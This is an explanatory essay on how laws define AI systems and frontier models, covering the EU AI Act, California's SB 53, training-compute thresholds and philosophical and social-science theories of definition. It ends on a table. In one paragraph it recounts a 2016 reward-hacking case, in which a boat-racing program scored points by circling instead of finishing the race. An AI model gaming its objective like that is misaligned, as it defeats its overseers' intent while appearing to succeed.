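# How legal definitions of AI systems and frontier models are chosen: accuracy versus workability

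## What a legal definition of AI has to do

Laws on artificial intelligence apply only to some software and some companies. A law's scope definition is the passage that specifies which ones, and the definition's coverage is the set of systems, models or developers that meet it. The European Union, California and New York have all passed such laws, and the people who draft and study them disagree about what makes a scope definition good. Some want it to capture what the technology is, or what makes it dangerous. Others ask only that everyone who applies it reach the same answer, much as census-takers need a shared rule for counting households.

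*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when it starts to apply. Most of the dispute is about what to regulate, and whom to regulate is also at issue where a law singles out large developers.

### What the definition does

A scope definition determines who has duties under a law. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, a company that trains a "frontier model" must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. It must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. If the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before, it must also write, publish and follow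 a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A company whose largest model falls just short of the definition has none of these duties.

The definition also has to give companies notice of their duties, because it is fair to punish a company for neglecting a duty only if it could have known that the duty applied. Schuett traces this requirement to the principle of legal certainty in EU law and the vagueness doctrine in the United States. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that an unclear definition also causes practical problems, because cautious companies do more than the law requires, others break it by accident, and the public pays for the extra litigation.

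The definition binds regulators too. In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) describe the usual American arrangement, in which Congress defines a key term to set the limits of an agency's authority, and the agency then writes rules concrete enough for companies to know how the law applies to them. Courts settle disputes over whether the rules fit the definition. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of "small electric motor", a term in a US energy statute. In 2010 the Department of Energy read the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court upheld the rule in 2011 because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts at the time accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous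 statute.

The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court hearing the same case now would probably compare the two readings and choose the one more faithful to the statute. It would review an agency's decision about which models count as "frontier" in the same way, unless Congress had expressly told the agency to define the term. A statute that leaves its scope unclear therefore leaves more for judges to decide.

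### Who writes the definition, and who can change it

Legal definitions of AI appear in three kinds of text: statutes, regulations and guidance. A statutory definition is part of an act that a legislature passed, and only the legislature can change it unless the act gives someone else that power. A regulatory definition is part of a binding rule that an agency issues under such an act. Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law means. It is not binding, but companies can learn from it how the agency intends to act.

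Rules are easier to change than statutes, but changing them still takes time. A US agency must normally publish its proposal, take and respond to public comments, and then wait at least 30 days before the new rule takes effect. Van Arsdale and Frazier collect estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration estimates its own average at three and a half years. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the procedure or let an agency decide what the definition covers. For example, the federal pesticide statute counts as a "pest" any organism that the responsible administrator declares to be one.

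A definition that contains a number may need to be updated quickly. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly and that the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

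The AI laws now in force differ in who can change their definitions. The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for the most capable models and authorises the European Commission, the Union's executive, to amend it. California's SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes.

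Guidance has the least legal force of the three. In July 2025 the Commission published *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which state that they are "not binding" and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission reserved the right to amend or withdraw its companion text, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer would still be unwise to ignore either document because, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading of the Act.

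Renaming AI does not by itself change which systems a law covers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on December 4 he called the new name "a much more accurate term", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, so each law still covered the same systems. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That definition could change which systems are covered if Congress or an agency adopted it.

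### AI systems and frontier models

Lawmakers have set out to define two things. The broader one is the AI system, the subject of general AI laws such as the EU's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system, in short, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an email spam filter that learned from messages people had labelled as spam or not spam. A system that meets this definition can fall under the Act, but the provider's duties depend on further categories, and for many systems there are very few.

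The narrower category is the frontier model, a mainly American term for the most advanced general-purpose models, which can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. SB 53 defines it as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's counterpart, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", has a lower threshold of 10^25. Crossing the EU threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the model counts as covered unless its developer shows otherwise.

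Regulators have different concerns about spam filters and frontier models. With a spam filter, they usually worry about how someone uses it, for example to screen job applicants instead of emails. With a frontier model, they worry about what it might be able to do, including things its developer did not foresee. This is partly why the definition of an AI system consists of words that lawyers must interpret, while the definition of a frontier model relies on a quantity that engineers can estimate.

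### Counting training compute

That quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts which token comes next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

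Nobody has to count them one by one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction (the forward pass). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) costs about twice as much. That makes two operations plus four, and hence the estimate that *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the standard approximation:

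training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is more than three times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's, so the same model is presumed to be covered by the EU's rules but is not a frontier model under California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 is close to this example; a table in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it at 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

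The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give the same formula for some large models, and a second method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. In one worked example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their peak of 300 trillion operations per second, which comes to about 10^23 operations. Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that leaves a range of roughly 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which does not cross either threshold. A developer whose estimate came to 0.9 × 10^25 could not be sure that its model was below the European threshold.

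The total also depends on the model's design and on which computing the law includes. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and *UberWeb* counts only those. SB 53 includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission also counts the computing used to generate artificial training text that is not publicly available, even text the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Safety testing of a finished model need not count. The computing that went into a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from does not count either, so two models of similar ability can have very different totals.

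### Accuracy and workability

Legal definitions of AI can be judged by two standards, accuracy and workability. Accuracy is how well a definition captures the nature of the technology, or the feature that gives a reason to regulate it. Workability is how easily regulators, developers and courts can apply the definition and reach the same answer.

Lawmakers tend to ask for both accuracy and workability. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, calls for the notion of "AI system" to be defined clearly enough to provide legal certainty and gain wide acceptance, but flexibly enough to accommodate rapid technical change. SB 53 is more detailed. Its yearly review is meant to ensure that the definitions "accurately reflect technological developments" and that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier. The reviewers must also weigh whether a company can tell before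 training begins that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The statute has no rule for resolving conflicts between these aims.

A legal definition of AI can be accurate in two senses, which are often confused. It can match what AI is, or it can match the risk by picking out the cases that give lawmakers a reason to act. The US Department of Defense aimed for something like the first when it defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which the Carnegie Endowment (2022) contrasts with definitions based on technical traits. A definition can do well in one sense and badly in the other. Almost anyone would call a program that plays board games AI, but hardly anyone thinks it needs to be regulated. Schuett concludes that lawmakers should drop the term "AI" from scope definitions and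 name the risky techniques, uses and capabilities directly.

A definition can fail in the second way by being over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases outside the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases within that purpose. For example, a law on physical safety might cover "machines that succeed in achieving their goals", a phrase close to some academic definitions of AI. Two of the examples below come from Schuett.

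| | The law has reason to reach it | The law has no reason to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| **The definition covers it** | A self-driving car that reliably completes its trips | A game-playing program that wins (over-inclusion) |
| **The definition misses it** | A self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians (under-inclusion) | A game-playing program that always loses |

The lower left cell is the alarming one, because the car falls outside the law when it performs badly. A definition can easily be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, as this one is. Workability, which the table does not show, concerns whether two people would put the same car in the same row. They might not, because the phrase does not specify how often a machine has to succeed.

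Compute thresholds, by contrast, are easier to apply but track risk only indirectly. The law is meant to address risk, which is hard to measure. Capability is easier to measure, but generally only once the model exists. Training compute is easier still, and a developer can estimate it in advance. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that stacked proxies are prone to drift from their purpose. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) accepts compute as a workable proxy for now. He thinks it is more pressing to work out how to catch the most worrying capabilities without holding back development than to settle which definition is technically correct.

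*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's legislature declared that it wanted to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", so its 10^26 threshold is already under-inclusive by that aim. Anthropic can still easily apply the threshold to its own models, but Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing used to train them have typically been too high.

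## Arguments from philosophy and legal theory

California's threshold is easy to apply but misses some leading models. How much this matters depends on what a definition is for, which philosophers and legal theorists were debating long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. Their distinctions help show where those who favor accuracy and those who favor workability disagree.

### Kinds of definition

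In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke distinguished the nominal essence of gold from its real essence. The nominal essence is the "abstract Idea to which the Name is annexed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People call a thing gold if it is yellow, heavy, malleable and so on. The real essence is the inner constitution that gives gold those properties. Locke did not know what it was, but chemists now know that every gold atom has 79 protons. A real definition is an attempt to state the real essence and can be false, whereas a nominal definition only specifies what a word stands for.

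*Real and nominal definition* explains the difference between the two kinds of definition by the direction in which a sentence is read. Read from left to right, "a puppy is a young dog" makes a claim about puppies. Read from right to left, it introduces "puppy" as a short name for a young dog. Most statutory definitions work from right to left. Philosophers call such definitions stipulative, because someone decides what the word will mean for a given purpose, as California's legislators did with "frontier model". No experiment could prove a stipulative definition wrong, but critics can show that it was a poor choice.

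An essential definition of AI, one that tries to state what makes a system AI, is a real definition in Locke's sense. But AI may have no essence to define. All gold has the same atomic structure, whereas a chess program that searches through possible moves and a spam filter that learned from labelled email have no obvious mechanism in common that a spreadsheet lacks. What people call AI also changes. John McCarthy, who helped to coin the term in 1955, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more" (quoted by Schuett). A taxonomic definition avoids the difficulty by sorting cases according to stated, checkable criteria, without claiming that the criteria capture what makes a system AI. A compute threshold is a taxonomic definition, and also what philosophers call an operational definition, one that defines a term by a measurement procedure.

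Stipulating a meaning need not be arbitrary. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure he called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. One of his examples was "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales and other swimming animals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, less importantly, simple, but he allowed similarity to give way to the other aims. The zoologists departed from ordinary usage because their concept let them state many more general truths about animals, which is what Carnap meant by fruitfulness.

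Carnap was writing about science, where a fruitful concept helps to state laws of nature. The nearest equivalent in legislation is a definition that picks out the cases the law exists to deal with. Applied this way, his tests separate the two senses of accuracy. Similarity to ordinary use is accuracy about what AI is, and a legislature can give up much of it, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Fruitfulness is accuracy about risk, and exactness is a large part of workability. Carnap wanted both exactness and fruitfulness, but he gave no formula for trading one against the other.

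### Rules and unforeseen cases

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that there are limits to how exact legal rules can be. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The word "vehicle" has a settled core, which includes cars, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases such as bicycles and toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) Hart called this the open texture of law and gave two reasons for it. People who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Until a child turns up with an electric toy car, nobody has weighed her pleasure against the quiet of the park. Someone then has to decide whether to allow the toy car, because the meaning of "vehicle" does not settle the question.

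AI laws also face borderline cases like Hart's toy car, such as a small model that learned from a large model's outputs, or a team of software agents that all run on the same model. A drafter can deal with some of these by adding detail, as the European Commission did when it listed which computing counts toward a threshold. Hart warned that drafters achieve this kind of certainty by blindly deciding cases in advance, before they know the details. Open texture is therefore a problem for both descriptive definitions and numerical thresholds. No description of the technology can settle every future case, and a threshold that does may settle some of them badly.

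Hart's critic Lon Fuller pointed out in 1958 that a rule can be hard to apply even when a case falls within the core of a word's meaning. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that whoever made the rule meant to keep out memorials.

Frederick Schauer built a general account of rules on cases like this one in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule-maker concerned about something, such as noise or danger, picks out a feature that usually goes with it, such as being a vehicle. The rule therefore rests on a generalisation that sometimes fails, because some vehicles are harmless and some harmful things are not vehicles. Schauer added that people who treat the rule as a rule follow it even where the generalisation fails. A park keeper who admitted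 every vehicle that seemed quiet and safe would be applying the reasons behind the rule rather than the rule itself.

A speed limit shows why people might accept a rule that gets some cases wrong. Some people drive safely at 60 miles per hour and others dangerously at 50, but a driver and a police officer can both read a number. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper on how legal rules for new technologies go wrong, takes the example from Schauer and agrees with him that a limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. If so, a critic of an AI law needs to show that its errors do more harm than agreement on what it requires does good. Finding a harmless model that the law covers or a dangerous one that it misses isn't enough, because any rule will produce both.

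Legal theorists call an instruction such as "drive safely" a standard. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the level of detail as a separate choice. A speed limit could vary with the weather, the road and the weight of the vehicle and still be a rule. A court could also apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. A legislature that finds its threshold too crude can therefore write a more detailed rule instead of adopting a vague standard.

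Kaplow compares rules and standards by cost. Rules are more expensive to write, because their content must be worked out in advance, and standards are more expensive to apply, because their content must be worked out in each case. Rules therefore make most sense where the same situation comes up often, as speeding does. Few companies train frontier models, so on frequency alone a standard might be adequate, such as a duty on anyone whose model could cause a catastrophe. But a developer has to commit money to a training run before any court could say whether the standard applied, which favours a rule. The EU's rebuttable presumption combines the two by presuming that a model above a numerical threshold is covered, then letting the developer argue that it should not be.

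### The case for workability

The argument for workability starts from disagreement about what AI is and which of its dangers matter most, which is unlikely to end before lawmakers have to act. But people who disagree about principles can often agree about cases, and a law affects companies only through cases. Two definitions with the same coverage impose the same duties on the same developers, whatever theory lies behind each. So lawmakers should look for wording that everyone will apply in the same way, without trying to settle the theory. Social scientists do something similar when they define a war as any conflict with more than a set number of deaths.

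The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of the second step in 1995, calling such bargains "incompletely theorized agreements". People who want to protect an endangered species may believe that humans owe something to nature, that ecosystems would suffer without the species, or that it might yield a medicine. They can vote for the same statute without agreeing on the reason. Sunstein thought that courts and legislatures in a divided society depend on such agreements, which also let people show mutual respect by not attacking each other's deepest beliefs. Similarly, a legislator worried about biological weapons and one worried about the power of a few companies could both accept a law that covers the largest models.

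A proposal from November 2026 applies this thinking to AI development. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take this to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. The phrase is vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that opponents of pacing accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, while supporters promise benefits that pacing would not bring. He expects policymakers to take up a flawed version of pacing unless someone works out a better one first.

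Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work counts as making AI more capable. They would limit how much computing AI companies use for such work, by law or by voluntary commitment. That requires a line between "capabilities activities" and everything else, but much research falls on both sides of any natural line. Studying a model's inner workings, for example, can help people both check the model and improve it.

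Westover and Sheffield set three conditions for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress. This must remain true when companies relabel or rearrange their work to escape the restriction. And the definition must be fairly simple to apply, so that "reasonable experts should largely agree" on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree on how much that activity adds to capabilities. Westover and Sheffield do not claim to offer a perfect metric of what improves AI, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for one. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than count capabilities work as harmless, and they care less about how the definition classifies activities that use little computing.

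A companion proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), describes how the definition would be used. Companies would log their computing jobs, and AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort them. Each company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot use the exempt computing in ways that greatly advance capabilities.

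Both proposals accept that some projects will be misclassified, but they require the definition to be accurate overall. A definition that failed to slow AI progress would be useless however well the experts agreed on it. Westover and Sheffield also show that more than one definition can meet their three conditions. In their example, classing everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three, and nobody could dispute how the definition applied. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies with computing resources for safety research, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Both reasons come from the purpose of the restriction and could not be derived from expert agreement.

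Westover and Sheffield also require that experts agree on what the definition covers, but whether they would is still unknown. Only a trial in which people independently classify real projects could establish this. If the definition proves hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both, which would increase agreement by broadening the definition.

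### The case for accuracy

In 1992 the US Congress, which expected digital tape to take over home recording, passed the Audio Home Recording Act, requiring makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties on their machines. The Act applied to devices that copy "digital musical recordings", a term it defined to exclude recordings stored on computer hard drives. Later in the decade, the recording industry sued the company selling the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its music from a hard drive. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the appeals court saw that a ruling for the company would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but ruled for it anyway because the wording was plain. The definition was workable in that a court could apply it and a manufacturer could have predicted the result, but it was clearly wrong for its purpose, and the Act became obsolete.

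Even an agreement between the parties gives little protection against evasion. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. On the paper's reading, an object is in orbit only once it has completed a circuit, so the missile did not break the treaty, although it could reach the United States while evading the American early-warning system. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted a ban that named such missiles.

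The paper calls this kind of failure governance misspecification, meaning that a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. The name comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would require finishing the race. The program instead scored more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, while crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. The paper compares a law's purpose to winning the race and its wording to the points.

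In definitions of frontier models, where compute stands in for capability and capability for risk, each proxy lets some cases escape. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models are highly capable foundation models, and that 80% of the dangerous models in that group exceed the compute threshold:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The law then covers 64% of dangerous models, even though neither proxy seemed bad on its own. The figures are invented, but the paper gives a reason to expect the law to miss dangerous models at the first step too, since a model could be dangerous without being a foundation model or highly capable in general. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, partly allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data.

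Technical thresholds also become less accurate over time. The limit in the American export controls on supercomputers rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times higher. By then raising it hardly helped, because buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers. The government nevertheless kept using the measure until 2006. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that a fixed threshold for training compute will become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross it, including many that worry nobody, and as training methods improve, developers will be able to build dangerous models below it.

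These histories show convincingly that a clear definition can fail, but not how often, because the paper picked its cases to illustrate failure and, as it acknowledges, makes no detailed comparison with rules outside emerging technology. The paper also accepts that proxies are sometimes needed. It says a compute threshold or something like it was "almost certainly necessary" to make the executive order work, and it prefers the rule "no vehicles in the park" to a ban on annoying or endangering other visitors. It recommends that lawmakers avoid proxies where they can, state a rule's purpose in its text, review the rule regularly and give agencies the power to update it quickly.

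Regulators can update a legal definition fairly quickly, though it may still take a year. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia altered two of its chips to fit within the limits and kept selling there. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The rule that covered the altered chips came in October 2023, and it took effect within a week because the department waived the usual 30-day wait. The altered chips had complied with the original definition, so officials had to know its purpose to see that it had failed and to write the new rule.

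Another question is whose agreement on a definition counts. Regulators and developers apply an AI law's definitions every day, but the law may exist partly to protect people who don't, such as a job applicant whom software has screened out. Officials and companies could agree on a threshold that is easy to check but that few systems cross, which would leave her no better protected. European law gives her some claim to be considered. Schuett quotes the EU's Court of Justice as holding that people must be able to establish what their rights and obligations are, and he concludes that people without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to apply a legal definition. Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it has classed as something other than capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. Outside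 readers could then object to particular classifications, if they knew enough about AI research to judge them.

### Dropping the word "AI"

Schuett bases his advice to drop the term "AI" from scope definitions on six requirements for a legal definition, drawn from EU and American law and from good legislative practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive, because in the EU the principle of proportionality forbids measures that go beyond what their purpose requires. It should not be under-inclusive, or the law will be ineffective. It should be precise, so that a case clearly falls inside or outside it, and understandable to those it affects. It should be practicable, meaning people can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

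Existing definitions of AI do badly on this list. Many compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself hard to define. Others replace "intelligence" with "goals" or "rationality", which are also hard to define. Schuett asks, for example, how often a system would have to choose the best action to count as rational. Nevada's legislators had already run into the problem in 2011, when they passed the first American law on driverless cars and defined AI, roughly, as the use of computers to make machines imitate human behaviour. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, commentators soon noticed that the law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

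Schuett proposes that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and define whatever causes it. He sorts the causes into technical approaches (such as reinforcement learning), applications (such as facial recognition) and capabilities (such as moving physical objects). A law can combine them. One of his examples would apply to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on examples labelled with the right answer). He argues that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already worked much like this, because the term "AI" was an "empty shell" and lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined the draft's scope.

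He then marks his own proposal against the six requirements. He admits that the marking is subjective.

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
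| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett's proposal to define scope by risk improves workability more than accuracy, since nearly all the gains are in precision, understandability and practicability. Every definition in the table is still under-inclusive, and only those based on applications avoid over-inclusion. A definition based on the ability to move physical objects, for example, would cover both industrial robots and vending machines, which, as Schuett points out, present very different risks.

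Combining elements can remove harmless systems from a law's coverage, but each extra condition can also remove dangerous ones, and none can bring in a system that the other conditions missed. Schuett's example would not cover a police force whose facial recognition software learned by a method other than supervised learning, although that software might misidentify just as many people.

So the proposal partly replaces the problem of definition and partly moves it to other words. Schuett makes a similar point against leaving the word "AI" for judges to interpret, which he says would change only "the actor who has to solve it". Under his own approach, someone must still interpret the new words, but the change is worth making where those words are easier. Lawmakers who worry about self-driving cars can borrow a technical standard that sorts them into six levels of automation, and EU data protection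 law already deals with decisions made without human involvement. Borderline cases will still cause disputes, but lawyers know more about cars and automated decisions than about the nature of intelligence.

The approach is much less useful for a model that can do almost anything. No single application defines such a model, and its most important capability is its generality. Schuett discusses future systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. He doubts that anyone could define generality precisely enough for a law, and suggests defining capabilities that might lead to it, such as "recursive self-improvement", which he describes as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. Read literally, that description could include a spam filter that keeps learning from its users' corrections. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*,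 Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) offer separate advice for general-purpose AI on choosing what to regulate. They also recommend using constraints elsewhere in the ecosystem around a model, so that less depends on the definition of the model itself.

### When two definitions come apart

The argument for workability relies on the claim that definitions with the same coverage impose the same duties. That is true at any one moment. A hypothetical country choosing between two definitions of a frontier model illustrates what happens later. The compute definition covers a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the capability definition covers a model if it scores at least 70 out of 100 on a test of dangerous abilities. Models A, B and C exist in the first year, and D, E and F appear two years later.

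| Model | Training operations | Test score | Compute definition | Capability definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (year 1) | 3 × 10^26 | 82 | Covered | Covered |
| B (year 1) | 2 × 10^26 | 75 | Covered | Covered |
| C (year 1) | 4 × 10^25 | 51 | Not covered | Not covered |
| D (year 3) | 6 × 10^26 | 94 | Covered | Covered |
| E (year 3) | 5 × 10^25 | 85 | Not covered | Covered |
| F (year 3) | 2 × 10^26 | 48 | Covered | Not covered |

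In the first year the choice affects no company, so the legislature might sensibly pick the compute definition, which is cheaper to apply. Two years later the definitions give different results for E, which its developer trained very efficiently, and for F, which took a lot of computing but turned out to be harmless. Philosophers would say that the two definitions began with the same extension (the set of things they apply to) but never had the same intension (the condition a thing must meet to belong to that set).

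The compute definition is as workable in the third year as it was in the first. Everyone who applies it to E still gets the same answer, so a test of inter-coder reliability, which measures how often people classify cases alike, would not reveal a problem. The capability definition also has weaknesses. It depends on a single test and a cut-off that someone chose, and it would miss a model whose dangers the test did not measure. But it classifies E and F differently from the compute definition, which gives regulators a reason to look more closely at both.

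The first-year agreement does not settle whether to extend the law to E. A legislator who supported the compute threshold as a stand-in for capability will want to extend it. One who supported the threshold because it reached only companies able to afford enormous training runs will want to leave E alone, since E was cheap to train. In the first year they could vote together without discovering this difference, which is the advantage Sunstein saw in such agreements. If the statute had included a statement of purpose, a regulator would have known which of them to follow. But the legislators would then have had to argue about the purpose in the first year, when the disagreement might have lost the law its majority.

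## How the social sciences define what they count

Legislators can vote for the same threshold for different reasons, just as scholars can use the same list of wars without agreeing on what a war is. Political scientists have argued about such lists for decades and have written more than lawyers about how to choose a definition. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, an article in an Italian law journal, quotes the legal scholar Rashida Richardson's complaint that manuals for drafting legislation "pay scant attention" to definitions.

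### From concept to score

The rule a scholar uses to decide what to count is a taxonomic definition, since it sorts cases by stated criteria. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Sartori (1970) objected that many of his colleagues measured things before sorting them into kinds. In his view, nobody can say how democratic a country is without first deciding what separates a democracy from other regimes.

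Sartori arranged concepts on a "ladder of abstraction". "Armed conflict" is high on the ladder because it requires little more than organised groups fighting each other. "Civil war" is lower because the fighting must also be inside one state and involve its government. Under Sartori's rules, as Mair (2008) explains them, a scholar who wants a concept to cover more cases should drop some of its conditions. Applying it unchanged to cases that do not fit is "concept stretching". The PIC Lab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of "civil war", which scholars now use both for Syria's conflict of 2011 to 2019 and for any minor conflict with more than 25 battle deaths in a year.

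Sartori (1991), in *Comparing and Miscomparing*, used the name "cat-dogs" for groups that exist only because someone has lumped unlike things together. No generalization about cat-dogs holds, because what is true of the cats may be false of the dogs. The EU's term "AI system" runs a similar risk because it is high on Sartori's ladder of abstraction, where concepts cover more cases but specify fewer properties. It covers both spam filters and self-driving cars, which have so little in common that the AI Act needs further categories to assign most duties. Ooki, in *G.Satori’s Concept Ladder and its Criticisms*, reports critics' objection that not every concept fits on such a ladder. AI may not fit if the things people call AI share no set of conditions.

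Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, lists eight criteria. Roughly, a good concept should be close to ordinary usage (familiarity), have a memorable name (resonance), be short (parsimony), have attributes that belong together (coherence) and be distinct from neighbouring concepts (differentiation). Its cases should share many features besides the defining ones (depth), and it should help to build theories (theoretical utility) without upsetting the meaning of related terms (field utility). Gerring thinks that no fixed method can satisfy all eight, so scholars have to trade them off. For example, "a model trained with more than 10^26 operations" is short and has a sharp boundary, but it has less depth, since two models trained with the same number of operations may have little else in common.

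*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) gives the most widely used account of how a concept becomes a number. It distinguishes four levels, which the table shows for civil war and for California's frontier models.

| Level | Civil war | Frontier model in California |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Large-scale fighting between people of one country | The most powerful AI |
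| Systematized concept: one explicit formulation | Fighting inside a state, with its government taking part and both sides resisting effectively | A foundation model among "the very most advanced" systems |
| Indicator: a procedure for scoring cases | At least 1,000 deaths | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Score: the result for one case | Algeria, 1992: a civil war begins | A given model: frontier or not |

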